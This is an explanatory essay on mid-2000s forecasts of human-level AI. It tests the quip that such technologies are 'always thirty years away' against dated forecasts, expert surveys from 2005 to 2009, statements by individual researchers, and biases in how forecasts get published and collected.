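# AI Timelines in the Mid-2000s and the Claim That a Technology Is Always Thirty Years Away

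## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually that of a human. Researchers have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s. Around 2005, a handful of surveys and many public statements added new ones. Sceptics responded with a joke physicists make about fusion power, saying that human-level AI, too, is thirty years away and always will be.

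Whether the joke is right depends on what exactly it asserts, and that turns out to be more than one thing.

### The joke in print

The earliest firmly dated version comes from 1986, when the physicist John Sheffield said in a panel discussion on the prospects for fusion that the goal of commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away". He is quoted in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023), a review of 45 publications that estimated how many years away fusion was. The familiar wording appeared in Business Week in 1990. Robert Park, a physicist at the University of Maryland, told the magazine that people had been saying "Fusion is 30 years away—and always will be", and added that it now seemed to be 60. A web page on the history of the phrase, *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, reprints the passage and traces the form of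 the sentence to an older quip that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be. The joke may well be older than 1986. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (2026) reports a failed search for its origin and one researcher's recollection of a fifty-year version from the 1960s.

The number of years in the joke has varied. In the publications that Takeda and colleagues collected, fusion was "always" fifty years away in 1996 and 2009, forty in 2014 and thirty in 2018. *Forever 20 years away* (Brooks, 2014) uses twenty. But Steve Cowley, then head of the UK's Atomic Energy Authority, said thirty on American radio in 2010, when others were still saying fifty. The number seems to depend as much on the speaker as on the state of fusion research.

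A version of the claim about AI was in circulation by 1993. That year the novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) acknowledged Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge then gave calendar years, saying it would be surprising if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

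By the mid-2000s the complaint was common. In 2006, Kassan wrote in *A.I. Gone Awry*, an article for Skeptic magazine, that the original goal of AI "recedes ever further into the future". A contributor to the forum thread *Why were early computer researchers sure that real AI was just around the corner?* (2008) cited an existing saying that AI had been ten years away for the past fifty, and another brought up fusion. *In the Year 9595*, by Skeptic's publisher Michael Shermer, applied the ten-year version to the Singularity, the moment at which machines overtake human intelligence. Other technologies have drawn the same complaint. Slate's *In technology everything is always five to 10 years away* (2017) lists decades of newspaper forecasts with that horizon, including computers built from thin-film chips (1987) and aircraft skins that detect their own damage (1990).

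### Three claims in one sentence

Taken literally, the joke means only that forecasters always predict the technology is the same number of years away. Listeners usually also take it to mean that earlier forecasts have proved wrong and that today's forecasts are therefore uninformative. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

Testing whether the distance stays the same requires a series of dated forecasts of the same event, whether or not the event has happened. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, researchers at two institutes concerned with the long-term effects of AI, tested the popular belief that AI is perpetually fifteen to twenty-five years off. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), they found that 21 of 62 expert forecasts, or 34%, predicted AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. They called this weak evidence that experts prefer that range. It was the most popular range,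 but about two thirds of the forecasts fell outside it, so "always" is too strong. Some of the record points to a growing distance. American Heritage (2001) reported that Marvin Minsky, head of MIT's AI laboratory, had promised in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation", and that the computer scientist Herbert Simon had promised machines able to do any human work by 1985. In 2001, the magazine described thinking computers as still "far off".

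A forecast fails only when its date passes without the predicted event. Simon's has failed. So has Sheffield's remark, if it is read as a forecast, because 25 or 30 years from 1986 ends between 2011 and 2016, and no commercial fusion plant existed then. Long-range forecasts take a long time to test in this way. When Armstrong and Sotala counted in 2012, 15 of the 95 AI forecasts they examined had failed, and most of the others were not yet due.

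A forecast can be wrong even if the forecaster never moves the date. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that fusion would generate electricity in a couple of decades. According to Modern Power Systems, when a reporter asked him again at the next conference, a couple of years later, how long it would take, he answered "Twenty minus two". Bhabha kept to his original date, unlike the forecasters in the joke, but fusion power had not arrived by the mid-1970s. Forecasters can also keep moving the date without yet having been proved wrong. If every expert between 2000 and 2020 had answered "thirty years", the predicted wait would have stayed constant, but the earliest predicted date would be 2030, so none of the dates would have arrived by the end of 2026.

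Past forecasts alone cannot settle whether today's forecasts tell us anything. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the history of AI forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had encountered a more general argument that the present generation deserves less trust because people have over-hyped AI before. He set out to see what the history could support (Muehlhauser 2016). Past failures discredit today's forecasts only if today's forecasters know no more than the ones who failed. Armstrong and Sotala offer some evidence that this was so, at least up to 2012. The spread in how many years away people predicted AI to be was nearly the same for failed forecasts as for the rest, and for non-experts as for experts, which led them to suspect the same habits of thought throughout. This is only a reason for suspicion, because two people can both say "twenty years" for very different reasons.

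Electric rocket propulsion is a counterexample. Drawing on sixty years in plasma physics, Turchi (2022) recalled in *Fusion power's future* that colleagues used to tell the same joke about it, also with a figure of thirty years. Hundreds of spacecraft now use electric propulsion. One success is little evidence of how often such technologies arrive, but it shows that a technology can be the subject of this joke and still arrive.

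### What people are waiting for

The founders of AI stated their ambition before anyone had a way to measure it. Their proposal for the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, quoted in Moor's *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2006), was based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Later forecasters chose different milestones, which could arrive many years apart. Simon chose the ability to do any work a person can, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and Vinge chose intelligence beyond the human. A reasonable working definition of human-level AI is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can, but people still disagree about whether it must match an average adult or the best specialist, whether it must be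 affordable, and whether one glaring weakness disqualifies it. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a program could behave just as a person does and still lack a mind. Armstrong and Sotala set that question aside and judge forecasts by behaviour, because observers can check it. Even standards based on behaviour shift, because many people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it.

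Fusion has clearer milestones, though people often confuse them. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen, at around 150 million °C. The standard measure, Q, is the ratio of fusion power to the power that heats the fuel, as Windridge (2018) explains in *Nuclear fusion*. A Q above 1 is called scientific energy gain. The Joint European Torus in England reached 0.64 in 1997, and the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, passed 1 in December 2022. By May 2026, according to Gizmodo, the Californian laboratory had achieved ignition, the point at which the reactions sustain themselves, ten times. None of these results supplied electricity to a grid. Scientific gain leaves out losses in the lasers and other equipment, and the Californian machine fires one to three times a day, whereas a laser power plant would need about ten shots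 a second. An older conference paper by Brown, of the National Research Council of Canada, described breaking even on energy as "only the first step" towards a practical reactor. Two further milestones matter for forecasts: a demonstration plant, which is the first to send electricity to a grid, whatever the cost, and a commercial plant, which can sell its electricity at a competitive price.

A forecast for a demonstration plant can differ widely from one for a commercial plant. In September 1990 the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990), a panel reporting to the US energy secretary, laid out a programme with a demonstration plant operating by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. Fusion was therefore 35 or 50 years away, depending on which plant was meant. The year 2025 has since passed with no demonstration plant. This does not quite prove the committee wrong, because its forecast was conditional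 on the United States committing itself to the programme.

### Measuring how far a date moves

Vinge's worry about "relative-time ambiguity" points to the main distinction, which is between a forecast's horizon and its implied date. The horizon, such as "thirty years away," is the number of years between when someone makes the forecast and the date it gives. The implied date is the year of the forecast plus the horizon. A forecast made in 2000 with a horizon of 30 years has an implied date of 2030.

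The slip rate is the number of years by which the implied date moves later for each calendar year that passes:

slip rate = (later implied date − earlier implied date) ÷ (years between the two forecasts)

Suppose a forecaster says in 2000 that a technology will arrive in 2030, and in 2010 that it will arrive in 2040. The implied date has moved ten years in ten years, so the slip rate is 1. The horizon is 30 years both times, exactly as in the joke. At a slip rate of 0, the date stays fixed and the technology gets a year closer every year. Between 0 and 1, it gets closer by less than a year each year. Above 1, it moves further away, as in Kassan's complaint about AI.

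| Forecasts | Earlier implied date | Later implied date | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha on fusion, 1955 and about two years later | about 1975 | about 1975 | 0 |
| A newsgroup joker on fusion, for 1976 and 2006 | 2016 | 2031 | 0.5 |
| The invented example, 2000 and 2010 | 2030 | 2040 | 1 |
| Briefings that Turchi heard, 10 and 20 years into fusion research | year 20 | year 40 | 2 |

The newsgroup entry comes from a 2006 exchange that *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* also reprints. One person told the joke with forty years as the figure. Another objected that fusion had been forty years away thirty years earlier and was now only twenty-five years away. On those figures the horizon shrinks by half a year per year, so if the pattern continued it would reach zero in 2056, twenty-five years after the 2031 date implied by the 2006 estimate. Turchi remembers a worse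 pattern than the joke describes, in which the horizon kept growing. When the research programmes were ten years old the reactor was ten years away, when they were twenty it was twenty years away, and so on.

The calculation assumes that both forecasts are about the same thing. If they are not, it can show a slip even when no date has changed. For example, the 1990 committee gave 2025 for the demonstration plant and 2040 for the commercial one. Suppose a newspaper reported the first date as "fusion by 2025" in 1990 and the second as "fusion by 2040" in 2000. A reader comparing the two reports would calculate a slip rate of 1.5.

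A change of definition can also hide a slip. Suppose instead that the newspaper reported the commercial date of 2040 in 1990, and that in 2005 an expert expected the demonstration plant in 2040. The expected date of the demonstration plant has moved from 2025 to 2040 in fifteen years, a slip rate of 1, but the slip rate appears to be 0 because the headline year is the same.

The risk is greater in AI because forecasters seldom share a definition. Muehlhauser reads the excitement of the early 1980s as mostly about expert systems, programs that did commercially useful work in one narrow field. Counting those promises as forecasts of human-level AI would record failures of predictions that the forecasters never made. Armstrong and Sotala faced the same difficulty when they reduced each forecast in their collection to a single year. Where a forecaster had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent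 one, they used that date unchanged, reasoning that the collection held about as many of one as of the other. This may avoid biasing the average, but it doesn't protect a slip rate from bias, since a shift over the decades from modest definitions to ambitious ones would make the implied dates later even if no forecaster revised a prediction.

Loose wording causes a similar problem. One paragraph by Vinge, who was trying to be precise, can be read as giving dates up to thirteen years apart. His phrase "during the next thirty years" gives 2023 if read as a deadline. His range of 2005 to 2030 gives 2017 under the midpoint rule that Armstrong and Sotala applied, and 2030 if the reader remembers only the outer limit.

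## Reading the surveys of 2005 to 2007

Most experts surveyed from 2005 to 2007 expected human-level AI to be more than thirty years away. The median forecast was 80 years in the 2005 survey, more than 50 years in the 2006 survey and about 43 years in the 2007 survey. In the 2006 survey, 41% of voters chose "never". Only a fourth survey, from 2009, had a median of about thirty years, and its respondents were attending a conference on how to build human-level AI. The organisers asked different kinds of people different questions, and both differences affect the dates.

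### Bainbridge's 76 applications

In the early 2000s the US National Science Foundation promoted the idea that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were merging. Conferences on the subject led to three book-length reports, which described many possible applications. William Sims Bainbridge, who worked at the foundation, picked out 76 of those mentioned most often. He asked 26 of the reports' contributors when each might arrive and how beneficial it would be. The results are in an appendix to Bainbridge and Roco's *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (2006).

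The latest date in the appendix is 2085, 80 years after 2005. It is given for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain", but it refers to when the necessary computing power and scientific knowledge would exist, which could be some time before anyone built such a machine.

Bainbridge wanted the contributors' professional judgement of how far there was still to go, and did not expect accurate predictions. For that purpose, the order of the applications is more useful than the years. Of the 76 applications, 73 had a median date of 2050 or earlier, including nanorobots that perform surgery deep inside the body and profitable use of resources from the Moon, Mars or asteroids. The contributors also expected a complete map of the connections in the human brain by 2050. As a group, then, they thought it would take about another 35 years after the map was finished to build an equivalent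 machine.

The year 2085 itself is less reliable. Few of the contributors worked in AI, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, part of the research group's series on past forecasts. The contributors it mentions include a division director at the National Science Foundation, someone from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and someone from HP's laboratories. Bainbridge used the median so that the occasional answer of "never" would not distort the result, but he published no other measure of the answers. With 26 answers, the median is halfway between the 13th and the 14th. If those were 2070 and 2100, one person changing their answer could have moved the median by more than a decade. Every median in the appendix is also a year ending in 0 or 5, which suggests that people answered in round numbers.

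Luke Muehlhauser raised a different objection in *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 article for MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. He counted Bainbridge's respondents among several groups that contained too many enthusiasts for human-level AI. The respondents were enthusiastic about technology, but their answers show little enthusiasm for this application. They dated it later than anything else on the list and rated its benefit at 5.6 out of 10, and only six of the 76 applications scored lower. If the selection of respondents biased the date, it is hard to say in which direction.

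### The vote at Dartmouth

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a three-day conference, AI@50, to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that launched the field. The audience answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. For years, most people who cited the vote knew it only from summaries. AI Impacts, in its *AI@50 Survey*, described a seemingly informal poll of seven questions and could not establish how many people had voted. The organisers later gave the results to Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, one of whom had attended. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they counted 39 questions over the three days and published the votes on three of them.

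The best-known question was about the earliest that machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". There were 123 votes:

- within 10 years: 6 votes
- 11 to 25 years: 3
- 26 to 50 years: 14
- more than 50 years: 50
- never: 50

The middle voter, the 62nd, chose "more than 50 years", so the median horizon is over 50 years. The vote doesn't give a more precise figure, because someone who expected success in 2057 would have pressed the same button as someone who expected it in 3000.

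Summaries usually give the question as "When will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?", which leaves out the words "the earliest". The earliest date by which something could happen should come before the date by which a person expects it, so voters who took the original wording literally would have given even later dates if the organisers had asked for a best guess.

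The 50 votes for "never" are harder to interpret. Muehlhauser suggested that some voters took "every aspect" to include consciousness, which many people think, for philosophical reasons, a machine could not have. He suspected that far fewer would have said "never" if asked about machines replacing people in almost all jobs. Votes on two other questions that day give this some support. Müller and Bostrom report that only 15 of 110 voters chose "never" when asked how long it would be before "we will understand the architecture of the brain" well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and 19 of 89 chose it on a similar question about the brain's basic operations.

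If everyone who voted on the brain's architecture also voted on the first question, at most 13 people skipped the architecture vote, so at least 37 of the 50 who had said "never" to the first question took part in it. Only 15 people said "never" in the architecture vote. At least 22 people therefore thought science would one day understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought, yet believed machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Some may have pressed a button carelessly, and others may have doubted that anyone would bother to build the full simulation. But these answers fit a view about what machines can be in principle better than a forecast of slow progress.

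The median does not depend much on how one treats the 50 "never" votes. Of the other 73 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years". The median would have been 50 years or less only if a different wording had led at least 39 of the "never" voters to choose a date within 50 years.

The audience was almost evenly divided on the two questions about understanding the brain, which full simulation might require. Of 89 voters, 44 expected sufficient understanding of its basic operations within 50 years, and 51 of 110 expected the same for its architecture. In the first vote, 81% had put full simulation more than 50 years away or ruled it out. These results do not contradict each other, because understanding the brain might well come before building a machine that matches it.

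Accounts differ on who voted. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the voters as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, but Muehlhauser thought many were college students. The printed programme (Dartmouth College, 2006) lists 32 speakers, including the five 1956 participants who attended, and mentions 25 young postdoctoral researchers whose places the US military research agency DARPA had helped to fund. Even if all 57 voted, they made up less than half of the 123 voters. The published results do not separate professors from students, so they cannot show whether the leading researchers in the room voted differently from everyone else.

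### Two surveys among enthusiasts

In August 2007 Bruce Klein, a futurist who worked for the AI company Novamente and the Singularity Institute, asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He received 888 answers, far more than either of the earlier surveys received. AI Impacts reports in *Klein AGI Survey* that about half of the answers were before 2050, which puts the median close to 2050, about 43 years after the survey.

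The respondents were Klein's "friends", and there is no record of what kind of friends they were. If they had been a random sample of AI researchers, 888 answers would have estimated the share expecting success before 2050 to within about three percentage points, compared with about nineteen for a sample the size of Bainbridge's. But those margins account only for random sampling error, not selection bias. A futurist's friends are likely to differ from AI researchers in the opinion that Klein wanted to measure, and surveying more of them would not have corrected for that.

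Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed a much smaller group of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in March 2009. The conference was about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks a person can. According to Goertzel and colleagues, eleven respondents were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked for research organisations or companies, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen were doing AI research. Less is known about the respondents to any of the three earlier surveys, but this survey's answers were not anonymous, and the share of attendees who took part is unknown.

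The questionnaire was also more careful, with participants giving a best guess and dates at several levels of confidence for four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing humans altogether. For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. The 50% date was 31 years away. When the organisers asked participants to imagine $100 billion of extra funding, the dates moved by only a few years. This suggests that these researchers did not think lack of money was holding AI back.

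Participants did not all have the same version of the Turing test in mind. Some asked the organisers which one they meant, and the organisers suggested an hour-long conversation, because a simple chatbot might get through five minutes. One participant wrote in a 2010 blog post, also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, that they had always assumed the examiners would know enough about the brain and AI to expose a weak machine quickly, which is a much harder test than an hour of small talk. The post also pointed out the odd result that 42% of the 21 participants expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, while only 38% expected one to match a third-grader in that time, a difference of one person.

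### Comparing the four surveys

| Survey | What respondents dated | Respondents | Median answer | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | Having the knowledge and computing power to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" | 26 contributors to technology reports, few of them in AI | 2085 | 80 years |
| AI@50, 2006 | The earliest that machines could simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | 123 people at an anniversary conference on AI | After 2056 | More than 50 years |
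| Klein, 2007 | "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" | 888 acquaintances of a futurist | Close to 2050 | About 43 years |
| AGI-09, 2009 | Passing the Turing test | 21 people at a conference on general AI | 2040 | 31 years |

The dates get steadily earlier from each survey to the next, mainly because the surveys asked different questions of different people. Treating them as one series would give a slip rate of −11.25 between the first and last rows, as if the predicted date for human-level AI had moved more than eleven years earlier with each year that passed. Nothing in AI research between 2005 and 2009 would explain such a change.

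Klein's respondents expected machines to surpass human intelligence about 35 years before Bainbridge's contributors expected the means to build a machine equal to the brain. Surpassing human intelligence should take at least as long as equalling it, so definitions alone do not explain the order, and the choice of respondents must have made some difference. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) measured a similar effect in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In 2018 they put identical questions to randomly chosen attendees at two mainstream AI conferences and one on human-level AI, which incorporated that year's AGI conference. The human-level AI group gave earlier dates, and the choice of conference had a statistically significant effect on every forecast.

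The choice of respondents may matter less than the table suggests. When Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same question in 2012 and 2013, the median for people from AGI conferences was 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. That difference of at most ten years is much smaller than the 45 years between AGI-09 and Bainbridge. However, none of the four groups resembled Bainbridge's nanotechnologists and officials, so the comparison does not show how much of the 45-year gap came from the choice of respondents.

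Wording can have a larger effect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2016 survey that asked about human-level AI in two ways its organisers intended to be logically equivalent. One gave a median horizon of 45 years and the other 120, a 75-year gap that is wider than the whole range in the table. The people at AGI-09 were answering an easier question than those at AI@50, since a machine could pass for human in conversation while lacking many other human abilities, so their optimism does not explain all of the difference between the two results.

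Another difficulty is that only the AGI-09 organisers asked for probabilities. Readers often treat the answer to "when will it happen?" as the date by which the respondent sees a 50% chance. *AI Timeline Surveys* (AI Impacts, 2015) points out that respondents may or may not mean that. For example, a person whose probabilities matched the AGI-09 medians would give a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A gamma distribution, the kind of curve that Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted to each of their respondents' forecasts, passes very close to all three points. On that curve, the most likely year is about 2030 and the mean is about 2045. The same person could therefore consistently answer "when?" with 2030, 2040 or 2045, which are 21, 31 and 36 years from 2009.

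The surveys don't combine well into one figure. If AI@50 counts as 2056, the earliest date its median allows, the four medians average about 2058. But this average mixes the date of a successful conversation with the date of a machine equivalent to the brain, and no respondent was asked about anything in between. Pooling the individual answers would be no better, because Klein's acquaintances supplied 888 of the 1,058 responses and the result would mostly reflect their views.

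The AGI-09 organisers, Goertzel and colleagues, did not combine the figures, but wrote that their results concurred "in broad terms" with those of AI@50 and Klein. They argued that all three suggested that significant numbers of informed people considered human-level AI likely around the middle of the century, and perhaps sooner. A blogger objected in *when will the computers get radically brilliant?* (2010) that more than four fifths of the AI@50 voters had called human-level AI impossible or more than 50 years off. The blogger also thought that the AI researchers who attend AGI conferences are the most likely to believe in general AI, since they would otherwise have little reason to go.

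The objection defeats the claim that the surveys agreed. At AI@50 only 23 of 123 voters, or 19%, gave a date within 50 years, whereas the median at AGI-09 was 31 years. The more modest claim about significant numbers of informed people is easier to defend, because 19% of an audience that included many leading researchers is a sizeable minority. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the AGI-09 study, reported that even the 21 experts surveyed there "strongly disagree" about the timing and order of the milestones.

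At most 11% of the voters at AI@50 had the joke's figure of thirty years in mind. Thirty years falls in the range from 26 to 50 years, which 14 of the 123 voters chose.

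## Reading what individual researchers said around 2005

Ray Kurzweil told the audience at AI@50 that they could be confident of an AI able to pass the Turing test within 25 years. Moor reports that many in the audience disagreed. In the conference vote, only 9 of 123 people thought machines might simulate all of human intelligence within 25 years, though that task is harder than passing for human in conversation.

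Kurzweil was unusual in giving a date for human-level AI. Most other prominent researchers who discussed it in these years gave a very wide range, commented on a year someone else had chosen, or doubted that it would come soon. Those who gave dates reasoned mainly from the growth of computing power. Most of the others thought the field still lacked some essential idea.

### Dates based on computing power

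Kurzweil repeated his forecast the same week to fellows of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, he argued that the power of information technology, the resolution of brain scans and the amount of data about the brain were all doubling every year. He said scientists could turn the data into working models, as they had begun to do for the cerebellum with a simulation of more than 10,000 neurons. Engineers could then build machines that work on the same principles as the brain. He thought the brain's basic design must be fairly simple, because the human genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of compressed code.

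Kurzweil's 2005 book gave the date as the end of the 2020s. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected the ability to model the brain to follow closely behind the tools and data. This is the weakest step in the argument. Engineers can plot a scanner's resolution year by year, but there is no comparable measure of how well anyone understands the brain, so it is hard to tell whether understanding is keeping pace with the tools and data.

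In 2002 Kurzweil bet $10,000, with the winnings going to charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet against him. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), published in Wired, gave both men's reasons. Kurzweil said that scientists had reverse-engineered two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions and would understand its principles well within thirty years. He said engineers would then build a similar system and educate it hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person. Kapor replied that a computer without human experiences could not fool a smart judge who asked about them. He also expected scientists to abandon the comparison between brains and computers, as they had abandoned an earlier one between brains and telephone switchboards.

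Faster hardware would not answer Kapor's objection, which depends on whether a machine could learn enough about human experience without having any, for example from what people have written.

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the test the two men agreed on. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. This is much harder than the hour-long conversation that the AGI-09 organisers suggested. Each session includes at least three such trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass.

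Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being" by 2040. His argument, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), starts from the retina, the patch of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina watches about a million small regions of an image and checks each one for edges or movement about ten times a second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec knew that a program needs at least 100 instructions for each check. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, so a computer as powerful as the brain would need roughly:

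1,000,000 × 10 × 100 × 75,000 = 75 trillion instructions per second

Moravec rounded this up to 100 trillion. A personal computer in 2008 ran at about 10 billion, so it had to become 10,000 times faster, which takes a little over 13 doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. At those rates, personal computers would reach 100 trillion in about 13, 20 or 27 years, respectively. Moravec allowed 20 or 30 years.

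The calculation assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. Even if the brain needed ten times as much power as Moravec thought, computers would need only three or four more doublings, which would take about five years at the 1980s rate. The larger assumption is that once computers are powerful enough, someone will work out how to program them. Moravec acknowledged that this could be wrong. He said researchers would then find particular skills that robots could not match even with as much computing power as a whole brain, but he saw no evidence yet of such a "missing principle".

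Vernor Vinge was more cautious about trends. In *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he stood by 2030, the latest date he had given in 1993 for greater-than-human intelligence, provided the world avoided a major catastrophe. The date had not moved in fifteen years, a slip rate of 0. He thought better hardware made the event possible, but warned that using trends for outright forecasting "is asking for embarrassment".

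### Researchers who thought ideas were missing

John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth, objected to Kurzweil giving any date. In *The Reality Club* (McCarthy and Sawyer, 2002), a set of online replies to an essay by Kurzweil, he argued that human-level AI would require fundamental conceptual advances. "Maybe we'll have it in five years, maybe it will take 500 years," he wrote, though he doubted it would take 500. He also rejected Kurzweil's claim that progress was accelerating. He thought the railway, the telegraph, anaesthesia and the germ theory of disease had changed people's lives more in the nineteenth century than new inventions did in the twentieth.

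McCarthy had been giving this range for thirty years. He used the same figures in April 1972. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a 1977 version in which he said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

In 1972 McCarthy's range ran from 1977 to 2472, and in 2002 it ran from 2007 to 2502. As in the joke about fusion, both ends moved one year later for each year that passed, a slip rate of 1. But McCarthy was not postponing a promise. If a discovery is equally likely to come in any year, a forecaster still waiting for it has good reason to give the same range again.

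At AI@50, McCarthy was slightly more definite, calling human-level AI likely but not assured by 2056. That date is close to the middle of the earlier range of 5 to 500 years if the middle is measured in multiples, which makes more sense for a range this wide. Fifty years is ten times 5 and a tenth of 500, and counting from 2002 it gives 2052. The ordinary midpoint, about 252 years, gives 2254.

The conference had asked the surviving participants of the 1956 meeting what AI would be like in fifty years. Moor summarises their answers, which varied widely. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would do more planning and incorporate feelings by 2056, but would not reach human level. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match the human imagination. Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off, and worried more about the power they would give individuals and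 governments. Marvin Minsky gave no date. He said progress depended on a few bright researchers following their own ideas, and complained that too many students were choosing business or law instead.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that he strongly suspected machines with minds recognisably like ours would not arrive before 2030. He listed four abilities that any such machine would need: a two-year-old's object recognition, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. He thought achieving all four might take 10 years or 100, because researchers might need a new conceptual framework. His standard is easy to picture, but a machine could far exceed a four-year-old in language and still lack a six-year-old's dexterity.

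The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was the most pessimistic of those who put a figure on their doubts. He told IEEE Spectrum that life and intelligence were far more complex than believers in a singularity supposed, and that he doubted one would happen "in the next couple of centuries". He also hoped it would not happen soon. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes him as preferring a world where computers are "still very very stupid". Kurzweil, by contrast, believed he might live to see computers far smarter than people. Each man's wishes are a reason to examine his argument rather than rely on his reputation, though they don't show that his forecast was wrong.

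### Why published dates tend to be early

Muehlhauser concluded from several histories of the field that, after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the next few decades. He thought this was partly because researchers had learned from the failure of their earlier optimism. In 1984, during a commercial boom, senior researchers held a panel to warn their colleagues against promising too much, and introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. A search for individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power.

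People who expect AI soon also have more reason to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people tend to state beliefs they think others do not share, and that they worry more about events they expect soon. It gives the example of ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest will have no reason to. If each expects it in the middle of their decade, the median for all ten is 2050, but the median of the published dates is 2025, even though every writer is honest.

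People who compile forecasts can add to the bias. One collection counted the 2002 bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor, although both men took a position on the same date. A compiler could make the same mistake with the answers at AI@50 by entering McCarthy's "likely" as a forecast of 2056 and leaving out Selfridge, who answered no to the same question.

Compilers also find forecasts from people they already know. Of the 65 published forecasts Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Contractors for MIRI had assembled the original collection. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the circle of futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspected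 that compilers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. Of the 41 statements made since 2000 in the collection it studied, AGI researchers made 13 and futurists, who were slightly more optimistic still, made 6. Optimists may be more likely to go into AGI research, but AGI researchers may also know something that others do not, so the gap does not measure bias alone.

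AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys, and found that the median dates in the statements were less than a decade earlier. This difference probably understates the total bias, because the surveys may also overrepresent optimists. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI researchers, and about half of those were aimed at researchers working on general AI.

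### Checking a quotation

The statements above differ in their date, the event they refer to and how sure the speaker was. A reader should check all three before using a quotation as evidence of what people thought around 2005.

| Person | Year of statement | Event | Date | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2006 | Passing the Turing test | By 2031 | Confident |
| Vinge | 2008 | Greater-than-human intelligence | By 2030 | Would be surprised otherwise, barring catastrophe |
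| Moravec | 1999, reissued 2008 | Robot with a person's intellectual abilities | By 2040 | Believes it |
| McCarthy | 2006 | Human-level AI | By 2056 | Likely but not assured |
| Brooks | 2008 | Machine with a mind recognisably like ours | Not before 2030 | Strongly suspects it |
| Selfridge | 2006 | Human-level AI | Not by 2056 | None reported |
| Hofstadter | 2008 | Singularity | Not for a couple of centuries | Doubts it will be sooner |
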